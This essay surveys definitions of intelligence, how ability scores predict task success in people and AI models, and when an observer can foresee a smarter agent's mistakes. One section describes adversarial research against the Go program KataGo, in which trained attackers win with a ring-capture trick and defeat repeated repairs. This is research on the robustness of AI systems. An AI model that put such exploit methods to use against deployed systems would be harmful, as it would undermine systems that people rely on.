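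A similar construction works for any computable rule of behaviour. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, and punishes the agent for ever once it deviates. With enough weight on that environment, even an agent that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as we like. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

Legg and Hutter had conceded that changing the machine can change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but ruling them out on that ground requires a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found one. Requiring a short translation program from some trusted machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose the trusted machine.

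The defence is probably good enough for comparing a capable general agent with a random one. It is much weaker for comparing two capable agents with different strengths, which is the comparison a forecaster usually needs. Benchmark rankings similarly depend on the mix of questions, and including every computable environment does not remove this dependence.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

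Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence and measures it only over a stated scope of tasks, in practice those that matter to people. He argues that human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

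His main objection is to treating skill as intelligence. Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and that is evidence of a general ability to learn. A program that plays well may owe its skill to the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form, each task in the scope contributes

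$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Skill is the level the learner has to reach. Priors are the share of a good solution that the learner contains before training starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that the learner still has to work out, given its starting state and the simplest rule that fits its training examples. The full formula also weights each task by its value and averages over the tasks in scope.

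Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.2 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. If one needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.8, their intelligence scores are 1 and 0.5. The first is twice as intelligent on this task, though both end up equally good at it.

The definition therefore predicts errors during learning. For example, two bookkeepers move to unfamiliar software and get half their entries wrong at first. The fast learner's error rate halves every 10 entries and the slow learner's every 40. Before they master the software, the fast learner will make about 7 errors and the slow learner about 29. But if the slow learner has already made 400 entries when the fast learner has made 20, the slow learner's error rate is 0.05% and the fast learner's is 12.5%. An employer who wants this month's accounts done correctly should pick the slow learner,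 but the fast learner is the better choice if the software is about to change.

The fast learner may also never catch up. Chollet treats the highest skill a system can reach as a separate quantity, which he calls its potential, and he compares learning efficiency only at a level that both systems can reach. If the fast learner's error rate levelled off at 2%, the slow learner would keep making fewer errors indefinitely. Chollet also accepts that seeking novelty may speed up learning while exposing the learner to more danger.

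The definition fits ordinary usage fairly well. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that people more often call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts. The definition is less useful for a system that has stopped learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes this point about a closely related measure, the useful structure a system gains per unit of energy. A deployed system that no longer learns scores zero on that measure, but it may still be intelligent and do its job.

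Measuring learning efficiency is also hard. Chollet's test, ARC, consists of abstract puzzles that use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test like this may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. A forecaster would want evidence that people and systems that do well on the puzzles also recover quickly from errors at work. Chollet himself lists this kind of evidence among the things an ideal benchmark should provide.

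### Separating intelligence from competence

*Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* argues that Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence describes general competence, which also depends on senses, limbs, memory and processing speed. In the post's example, a person who loses both legs can achieve fewer goals in most environments, so the definition implies that they have become less intelligent, which seems wrong. The post reserves "intelligence" for the process that builds and updates an agent's understanding, and says that only unfamiliar circumstances reveal it. An agent already well suited to a stable environment might never need it.

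This separation helps with prediction because the forecaster knows which part to ask about. If a robot starts dropping items after its camera fails, its error rate has risen but its intelligence hasn't changed. How quickly it learns to manage with its other sensors does depend on its intelligence.

The boundary between learning something new and using existing knowledge is blurry, though. A commenter imagines a hunter-gatherer who can't climb a thorny tree and works out how to knock the fruit down with a long branch. The post's author replies that this may take no new learning, because the hunter could combine existing knowledge of branches and loose objects. Success at one new problem is therefore weak evidence of fast learning.

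The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines intelligence as something like instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. A commenter in the same discussion objects that a highly intelligent person may be weak-willed. Someone can correctly predict that a third drink will ruin tomorrow's interview, plan to leave after the second, and then order the third. Ordering it was an error by the drinker's own standard, although the prediction and the plan were sound.

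The objection works against any definition that counts results. It is weaker against Bostrom's wording, which covers skill at reasoning and planning but not necessarily acting on the plan. The commenter would rather define intelligence as the ability to form accurate, well-calibrated beliefs, which even a system that only watched the world could have. On either definition, high intelligence should mean fewer errors in forecasts. To predict what the drinker will do, we also need to know about the drinker's self-control.

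### Are the most powerful people the most intelligent?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. The person he was talking to asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although having many inventors like him helped Britain build an empire.

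This is a good objection to inferring intelligence from a person's achievements, but it mostly doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula. A ruler's career is a single run in a single environment, with an army and a police force supplied. The formula would score everyone across a vast range of environments from the same starting position, and there is no reason to expect Stalin to score highest. The drawback is that a record of worldly success then tells us little about a person's score.

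One reader argued that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, and asked whether Trump would be more effective with 10 more IQ points and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. A simple calculation supports the reader's argument. Suppose intelligence and power both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, which would be a strong link. In a population of a million, the most powerful person would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in power, but we would expect them to be only about 2.4 above average in intelligence, with roughly 8,000 people smarter than them. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* suggests the gap may also arise because voters don't want a schemer as leader and find it easier to check that a predictable, principled one will serve their interests.

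In another reply, a reader of the crossposted version of Patel's essay argues that one AI system could have both the physicist's understanding and the politician's social skill, which usually belong to different people, and could run as thousands of cooperating copies. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal commercial ways, with no single AI outthinking the world. The two views are similar, since thousands of cooperating copies would be something like a firm. In both, an AI's influence depends on how many copies run and what people let them control, as well as on how well each copy thinks.

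Power is a particularly poor guide to error rates because it lets an agent survive its mistakes. Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany would invade in June 1941, lost millions of soldiers, and still won the war. Someone who knew only how much power he had might have predicted the victory, but would have had no reason to expect good judgement.

The definitions therefore support different forecasts about errors:

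| Definition of intelligence | What an observer can predict about errors | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimisation power | The agent tends to reach outcomes that would be unlikely by chance | How often it misses a given standard |
| General competence | Few errors on average over a stated, weighted set of environments | The error rate on any one task, and who ranks higher under other weights |
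| Efficiency in acquiring skills | Fewer errors while learning a new task, and faster recovery when a task changes | The error rate on practised tasks, or once learning has stopped |
| Instrumental rationality, as a skill | Fewer errors in forecasts and plans | Whether the agent acts on its plans |
| Power | The agent often gets its way while it keeps its position, even after serious errors | How many errors it makes, and how it would do without the position |

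## How well does a measured ability score predict success on a particular task?

Legg and Hutter's formula requires someone to choose its weights. Psychologists instead start from a pattern in people's test scores, and AI researchers have adapted their methods to give each AI model a single capability score. In both cases, the score predicts average results over many tasks fairly well, but it is much less reliable for predicting whether one person or model will succeed at a particular task.

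### The general factor in human test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Researchers have since found the same pattern across nearly all mental tests. People who know more words are, on average, also better at arithmetic and at rotating shapes in their heads. The scores are positively correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no tendency to do so.

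The general factor, or *g*, summarises these correlations in one number per person, and IQ scores based on many different tests estimate it. It typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people on any one test. The rest comes from luck and from abilities that most other tests don't require.

Someone with above-average *g* can still score below average on a particular test. If *g* accounts for 45% of the differences in people's scores on a test, its correlation with those scores is about 0.67, because squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences it accounts for. A person whose *g* is one standard deviation above average, which is higher than about 84% of people and corresponds to an IQ of 115, is then expected to score 0.67 standard deviations above average on the test, but still has about an 18% chance of scoring below average.

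The correlations between test scores don't show that a single thing in the brain causes them. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson criticised Spearman's evidence for a single cause, because the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small, independent abilities and the tests shared some of them. A forecaster can use *g* without settling this question, as long as the new task resembles the tests. But *g* depends on which tests go into it, and a set of written puzzles doesn't measure punctuality or patience, which also affect how many mistakes people make at work.

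### From test scores to job performance

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of hiring research that later work has cited more than 6,500 times. They put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, after two corrections that raised it from 0.28.

The first allows for noise in the measure of performance, which is usually a supervisor's rating. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, so no test can match their ratings closely, even if it predicts the worker's true performance well. The second allows for range restriction. If a firm hires only high scorers, the workers it can study differ little in ability, and ability then seems to matter less than it would among all the applicants. (Height is a poor guide to who plays best on a professional basketball team for the same reason.)

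Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier researchers had made the second correction too large. Many of the studies tested people who already had the job and hadn't been hired based on that test, so the range of scores had probably narrowed very little. The paper's revised correlation is 0.31. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists, adds that structured interviews may predict performance better than ability tests.

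*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* disputes the revision. It defends correcting the studies of existing employees and denies that the true figure is much lower than 0.51. This argument has some merit, because an employer who hires only graduates has already selected partly on ability, even without a test. But the size of that effect needs measuring, and a correction that suits studies of applicants may be far too large for studies of existing staff. The lower estimate therefore looks more plausible, though perhaps a little too low.

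The dispute matters less than it may seem when forecasting how two particular workers will compare. The expected gap in their performance is the correlation multiplied by the gap in their test scores. The table applies this calculation to two applicants whose scores are one standard deviation apart, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Correlation | Share of differences in performance accounted for | Expected gap in performance | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
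| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 26% | 0.51 standard deviations | 66% |
| 0.31 | 10% | 0.31 standard deviations | 59% |

If the two are clerks, and clerks' weekly error counts have a standard deviation of 6, the higher scorer should make about 3 fewer errors a week on the older estimate and about 2 fewer on the newer one. This assumes that the correlation with supervisors' ratings also holds for errors, but those ratings also reflect things like effort and helpfulness.

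The same weak correlation is more useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, because individual prediction errors mostly cancel out. At 0.31, the top tenth of applicants by test score would on average perform about half a standard deviation better than the whole pool. The correlation for a given job could be higher or lower, though, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) urges employers to consider how much the estimates vary as well as their average.

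### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

An AI model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, because the newer model gets nearly everything right on the old tests and the older one gets nearly everything wrong on the new ones. The research group Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it likens to an IQ test, to compare such models. The index follows the item-response approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Its formula multiplies the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty by the slope, so scores rise faster with capability when the slope is larger.

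According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a statistical program estimates all these numbers together from the benchmark scores alone. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the index can compare two models that share no test. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 150.

The effect of a gain in ability score depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's example uses two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, with a slope of 0.21. A model whose ability score rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same 10-point gain removes about a third of the errors on WeirdML and almost two-thirds on ARC-AGI.

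Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for lucky guesses and known faulty questions. If a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This is sensible for measuring models' best performance, but someone who runs a model on a cheaper setting should expect more errors. Epoch AI also warns that developers can make a model look more capable than it is by tuning it to particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low overall despite being very good in its own field.

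### The index and paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its new model Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21%. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave capability scores of 174 for Fable 5.2 and 169 for Astra.

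The model that led by 5 points on the capabilities index had twice as many successes and failed about 59% of the time, compared with 79% for the other model. This is consistent with the formula if the Remote Labor Index has a slope of about 0.19, close to that of ARC-AGI. On WeirdML, the same 5-point lead should add only about 4 percentage points. Someone who had only the two capability scores would have picked the better model, but couldn't have known whether its lead on freelance projects would be 4 percentage points or 20.

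The agreement is also weaker evidence because the Remote Labor Index is one of the 59 benchmarks in the capabilities index. The test settings differ too. Anthropic's 41.3% is for Fable 5.2 at high effort, which allows the model more computation, while Epoch AI uses each model's best available score on each benchmark.

Like the Rasch model, this formula ranks the models in the same order on every benchmark, but their actual order sometimes differs. The table adds Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, lists it at 169.8 on the capabilities index. The benchmark scores come from the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

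| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | 170 | 169 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% | 61.2% | 65.5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6% | 64.8% | 68.1% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 53.9% | 41.4% |

Carbon and Astra are almost level on the index, yet Astra is 4 percentage points ahead at coding and Carbon is 12 ahead at business workflows. Fable 5.2 has a clear lead on the index but comes second at business workflows.

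Some of these reversals are probably noise. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rarely run tests under identical conditions, and it gives Astra 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science instead of 68.1%. With the lower score, Astra would no longer lead Carbon. Small tests add more noise. On the tax benchmark in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts and Astra 4.8%, even though Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 mainly for well-scoped everyday work. But the benchmark has only 50 assignments, so the gap is equivalent to three assignments. Noise is less likely to explain the 12-point gap on business workflows.

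Comparing models with people produces much larger reversals in ranking. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, most people get near-perfect scores on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single index can't produce both orderings, so the post uses four skill scores instead.

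### Success rates by type of task at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents independently complete the tasks its researchers give them. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These averages cover types of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models, 35% at launching training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* gives further success rates by broad category, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

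OpenAI calls this pattern jagged, but the pattern doesn't by itself rule out a single ability number. In the Rasch model, an agent succeeds 79% of the time when a task's difficulty is 1.3 units below its ability, and 25% of the time when it is 1.1 units above. Writing serving code may be 2.4 units harder than monitoring for every agent, in which case one ability number and a list of task difficulties would be enough for a good forecast. Some types of work may also involve longer jobs, which would explain part of the spread in success rates. A single number is not enough when the order of difficulty changes from one agent to another. The order differs between Carbon and Astra, and it differs far more between models and people.

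The rise since March may also overstate how much the agents improved. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The surgeons' overall error rates likewise depended on their mix of patients.

### Scoring tasks by their demands

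A model's average score on a benchmark has shown limited power to predict its results on individual questions, even within that benchmark. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) therefore presents an alternative method, which describes each task by the abilities it needs and each model by its level of each ability.

The method starts with written rubrics for 18 scales, which an AI model uses to rate the demands of every question. *Scales++* (2025) lists the scales and uses 16 of them to choose small sets of questions for cheaper testing. The scales include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. A question gets 0 on a scale if it doesn't need that ability, and up to 5 if it needs a great deal.

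The next step is to measure how a model's success rate falls as the demands rise. Its ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, and these levels together form its ability profile. Finally, a program called an assessor learns from the ratings and past results to predict whether the model will get a new question right. The assessor also uses a rating of how hard each question is to guess, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

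A simplified example with two scales shows what a profile adds. Model A has level 4 in logic and level 2 in social understanding, and model B has the reverse. Each task requires level 3 in one ability and none of the other, and the chance of success follows the Rasch model for the required ability.

| | Forecast from average ability (3 for both) | Model A's actual success rate | Model B's actual success rate |
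| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic task | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| Social task | 50% | 27% | 73% |

If half of the work is logical and half social, the average predicts the total number of errors exactly, but it is off by 23 percentage points for any single task.

Zhou and colleagues report that the real assessor has high predictive power on questions it hasn't seen, including ones from new tasks and benchmarks. The results on new tasks matter most to forecasters, because the work they want to predict is seldom on any benchmark. Another advantage of the scales is that a question's demands don't depend on which models have attempted it, whereas a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can shift slightly when other models' results are added.

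The main weakness is the ratings. The rubrics describe demands that make sense to people, but those may not be what causes a machine to fail. For example, counting the letters in a word looks easy, but many earlier language models got it wrong because they process text in chunks, not letter by letter. A four-hour software project is also harder to rate than an exam question, since its demands may become clear only once the work is under way.

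### When one number is enough

A single ability score is usually enough to pick the better of two models that are far apart in ability. GPT-5 has an ability score of 150 and Fable 5.2 has 174. Even on WeirdML, where scores rise slowly with capability, the formula predicts 59% for GPT-5 and 91% for Fable 5.2, and an unusual mix of skills would rarely reverse a gap that large. For two models with ability scores of 169 and 174, the predictions are 87% and 91%, and a modest difference in one relevant skill could easily put the weaker model ahead.

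A single score also works for forecasting total errors over a broad workload, if the mix of tasks resembles the mix used to compute the score. For a narrower workload, a narrower score helps. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law and finance, which weight each capability by how often real work in that field needs it. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 might have a mathematics score of 160, meaning it does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

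Each additional score needs its own data, though, and a full profile needs even more. Epoch AI gives a model a score in one of these fields only if the model has results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field, because scores based on less data would be too noisy.

A profile is worth the extra data when the decision depends on a particular kind of task, when the models are close in overall ability, or when a machine will replace a person with different strengths. If the task is specific enough to try out, a direct trial is better than either method. A hospital that wants a model to check drug doses could run it on 100 past prescriptions with known answers. That would usually estimate the model's success rate on similar prescriptions to within about 10 percentage points, whatever its score on a general index.

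## When can an observer rule out a mistake by a smarter agent?

An observer can rule out a particular mistake by a smarter agent if the agent has the observer's information, would consider everything the observer has considered, and is able and willing to correct itself. A casual chess player can usually assume all this about a chess program. The same assumption failed for the best Go programs, which beat top professionals but lost to a trick that amateurs can learn. So the foreseeable-error claim, that predictable mistakes disappear as intelligence rises, holds only under these conditions, which an observer has to check.

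### Efficiency in beliefs and in actions

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article in the online AI reference work Arbital, calls an agent "efficient" relative to an observer in a given domain if it never makes a real error there that the observer can systematically predict. A chess program can be efficient relative to a beginner but not relative to a grandmaster.

An agent's beliefs are efficient if the observer can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. Arbital's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms people at every mental task, wouldn't know the exact number, but we shouldn't expect to know that its estimate will be 10% too high.

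An efficient agent can still make large errors. Suppose one agent's estimates for 1,000 stars are all off by 20%, half too high and half too low, in no pattern the observer can find. Another agent's estimates are always 1% too high. If an estimate counts as an error when it is off by more than 10%, the first agent's error rate is 100% and the second's is 0%. But only the first agent is efficient relative to the observer, because the observer could improve every one of the second agent's estimates by lowering it 1%.

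An agent is efficient in action, relative to an observer, if its strategy has at least as much expected utility, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of. Arbital's example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Someone predicts that it will follow plan X, which would make a million paperclips, but an observer thinks of plan Y, which would make two million. If the AI is efficient relative to the observer, it won't follow X unless Y has a hidden flaw or X has a hidden advantage. The observer still can't conclude that it will follow Y, because there may be a plan that is better than both. Efficiency therefore supports forecasts of what an agent won't do along the way, whereas Yudkowsky's argument about Kasparov supported a forecast of who would win.

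### Share prices and chess programs

Prices of heavily traded shares come close to efficiency in beliefs. If many traders could foresee that a large company's shares would rise 10% next month, they would buy now and push the price up until the expected gain was gone. Prices can still be badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say when or in which direction. Arbital recommends being at least as sceptical of someone who claims to foresee a superintelligence's errors as an economist would be of an uncle who boasts about predicting General Motors' share price.

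A run of successes isn't enough to rule out a mistake. Someone who sells options, which work rather like insurance against price swings, can collect small profits for years and then lose everything in one crash.

Chess programs are a better guide to efficiency in choosing actions than share prices, which don't choose between plans. Nobody knows how to use a market to design a nuclear power plant so well that no engineer could suggest an improvement. But if a strong chess program makes a move that looks like a blunder to an ordinary player, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Arbital doesn't extend this to a grandmaster with hours to think, who may occasionally find a better move.

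One reader of the article applied the idea to Google Maps and guessed that when a route looks stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it is. Drivers can estimate this chance from their own records. A driver who was right in 8 of 20 past disagreements with the program should put the chance of being right next time at about 40%. That estimate is more useful than deciding whether the program is efficient, since few real systems will have a perfect record.

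### If the observer can foresee the error, so can the agent

The argument for expecting efficiency from very capable agents is that they would correct any error we could foresee. A comment under the Arbital article presents this as a proof with two premises. One is that an AI won't knowingly remain biased. The other is that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the errors left in its own predictions. Applied to an agent that estimates building costs, the argument goes as follows:

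1. Suppose an observer can foresee that the agent's estimates will be 10% too low.
2. The agent is better than the observer at predicting such errors, so it can foresee this too.
3. The agent won't knowingly remain biased, so it raises its estimates by about 11%.
4. The estimates are then no longer too low, which contradicts the supposition.

The weak step is the inference that the agent can foresee whatever the observer can. An agent can be better overall and still miss errors that a weaker observer catches. If the agent foresees 90% of its errors and the observer independently foresees 60% of them, then of every 100 errors, the observer will foresee 6 that the agent misses. The proof works only if the agent foresees every error that the observer does, which is very close to assuming the conclusion.

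Arbital's more concrete version is that any reasoning that lets us predict an overestimate should also be available to a superintelligence, which can then make the same correction. Whether this is true of a real agent depends partly on its information. If the observer knows that a building site has soft ground and the agent's survey omits this, the observer can foresee an underestimate, however intelligent the agent is. The agent could make its estimates right on average over many sites by adding an allowance for hidden problems, but its estimate for this site would probably still be too low.

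The agent must also search at least as widely as the observer. Arbital states this requirement for both kinds of efficiency. The agent has to be able to learn any model of the world that people use, and to find any useful strategy that people can think of. An agent that considers only designs in concrete will never find a cheaper one in timber, even if it compares a million designs and the observer compares three.

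An agent may have the right information and ideas but not notice that they apply. Most builders know that projects tend to run over budget, but many still treat their own project as an exception.

Finally, the agent must be willing and able to fix the flaw. A contractor may knowingly submit a bid that is too low because low bids win contracts, though that bid may not be an error by the contractor's own standard. An AI system may accurately describe one of its biases but be unable to retrain itself because its developers have frozen its settings.

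An observer who wants to rule out a mistake by a smarter agent needs to know about the agent's situation and goals as well as its ability. Greater intelligence should help an agent consider more options and notice flaws. It helps less when the agent lacks information, although an intelligent agent may know where to look for it, and it doesn't by itself make the agent want to correct a mistake.

### Why corporations fail the test

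Arbital disputes the claim that large corporations are already superintelligences, because outsiders can often see how a corporation could do better by its own standards. A company's share price often rises as soon as it fires a chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had considered a mistake for years.

A company's share price can be efficient even when the company is run inefficiently. A trader who sees that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which helps correct the price. But a trader who sees that the chief executive is incompetent may have no way to profit, because the share price is already low to reflect this. An investor could buy the whole company and replace the chief executive, but that takes far more money than buying a few shares.

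Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives examples of several of the conditions above. Having many employees doesn't always widen the search. A company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 probably couldn't have played much better than its strongest player, and so would have lost to the world champion. Companies gain much more from having many employees when the work divides into parts. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could.

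Companies also miss errors that their own staff could point out. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, perhaps because the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers. Executives also aren't always willing to do what is best for the company. For example, one may reject a profitable plan because it carries a risk of personal legal liability.

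### The Go programs that lost to a simple trick

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to 4,096 search steps per move, which they estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

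The attacker loses even to amateurs at Go. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it.

KataGo lost because it failed to detect the danger. The whole board is visible and its training rewarded winning, which rules out missing information and a different goal. More look-ahead helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

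People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an amateur can replicate the strategy. KataGo is therefore not efficient relative to an amateur who knows the trick, though it would easily beat the same amateur in a normal game.

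These results don't fit any single scale of ability. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

Many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. An ordinary player in those years was right to trust KataGo's judgement in a normal position. But people had mostly tried to win by playing well, so their failure to find a predictable blunder was only weak evidence that none existed.

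### Attempts to repair KataGo

To fix this weakness, KataGo's developer began training the program against the trick in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the trick was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the versions trained this way. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against that version, even when KataGo used more look-ahead.

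Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two further repairs, and found that new attackers beat all of them. One repair was to train an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how the original network processes the board.

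| Program | Repair | Look-ahead steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice from trick positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice that included newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Separately trained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
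| New Go program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers in the table all used variants of the ring. Tseng and colleagues found a different trick, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. This trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps of look-ahead, but worked less well against deeper look-ahead.

The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, the defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender, still won 81% of games against it at 512 steps, though only 4% at 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might give a full defence. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training the defender. The newest version they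 tested dates from May 2024, so it is unclear whether today's KataGo has the same weakness.

KataGo seems to be a poor test of the self-correction argument because it can't read about the trick or learn from a loss, since its network stays the same from one game to the next. A system that could do both might well stop falling for the trick after one defeat. The Go results therefore don't refute the argument for agents that meet all its conditions, but they do show that an agent can perform far above human level on average without meeting them.

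### How much depends on efficiency?

A commenter on Arbital's article on efficiency argues that efficiency is enough to produce many interesting effects of advanced AI but necessary for almost none of them, so few conclusions need to assume it. The assumption is strong because being efficient in belief relative to people roughly means being smarter than them in every way, whereas most discussions concern systems that are smarter in some ways. An AI could be economically valuable, or dangerous, while still making errors that people can foresee.

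The reply even claims that assuming efficiency makes the problem of building safe AI easier. A comment under Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* similarly says that many of the hard safety problems arise with systems that are not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour.

According to one rejoinder, efficiency is useful as a short answer to a common bad argument, in which someone predicts that a powerful AI will do X even though anyone can think of something that would serve its goals better. On this view, people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do, but an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is irrelevant because it couldn't even play chess at a superhuman level.

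The Go results count against that last claim, because KataGo plays at a superhuman level without being efficient relative to people who know the trick. The reply is also right that a forecaster usually needs to assume little. A forecaster who knows that a chess program checks the opponent's possible responses can predict that it won't leave its queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, even if the program makes subtler mistakes elsewhere.

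### Errors that no amount of intelligence removes

An agent that has to guess the result of a fair die roll in advance will be wrong five times in six. An observer can predict this error rate exactly but can't suggest a better guess, so the agent is efficient even though it is usually wrong.

Some of these errors come from missing information that the agent could obtain, as when a new survey would reveal soft ground under a building site. Others come from chaotic systems, in which tiny uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits how well any agent, however intelligent, can predict such systems. For example, the weather simulations they describe do worse after about 10 days than a guess based on the location's climate records.

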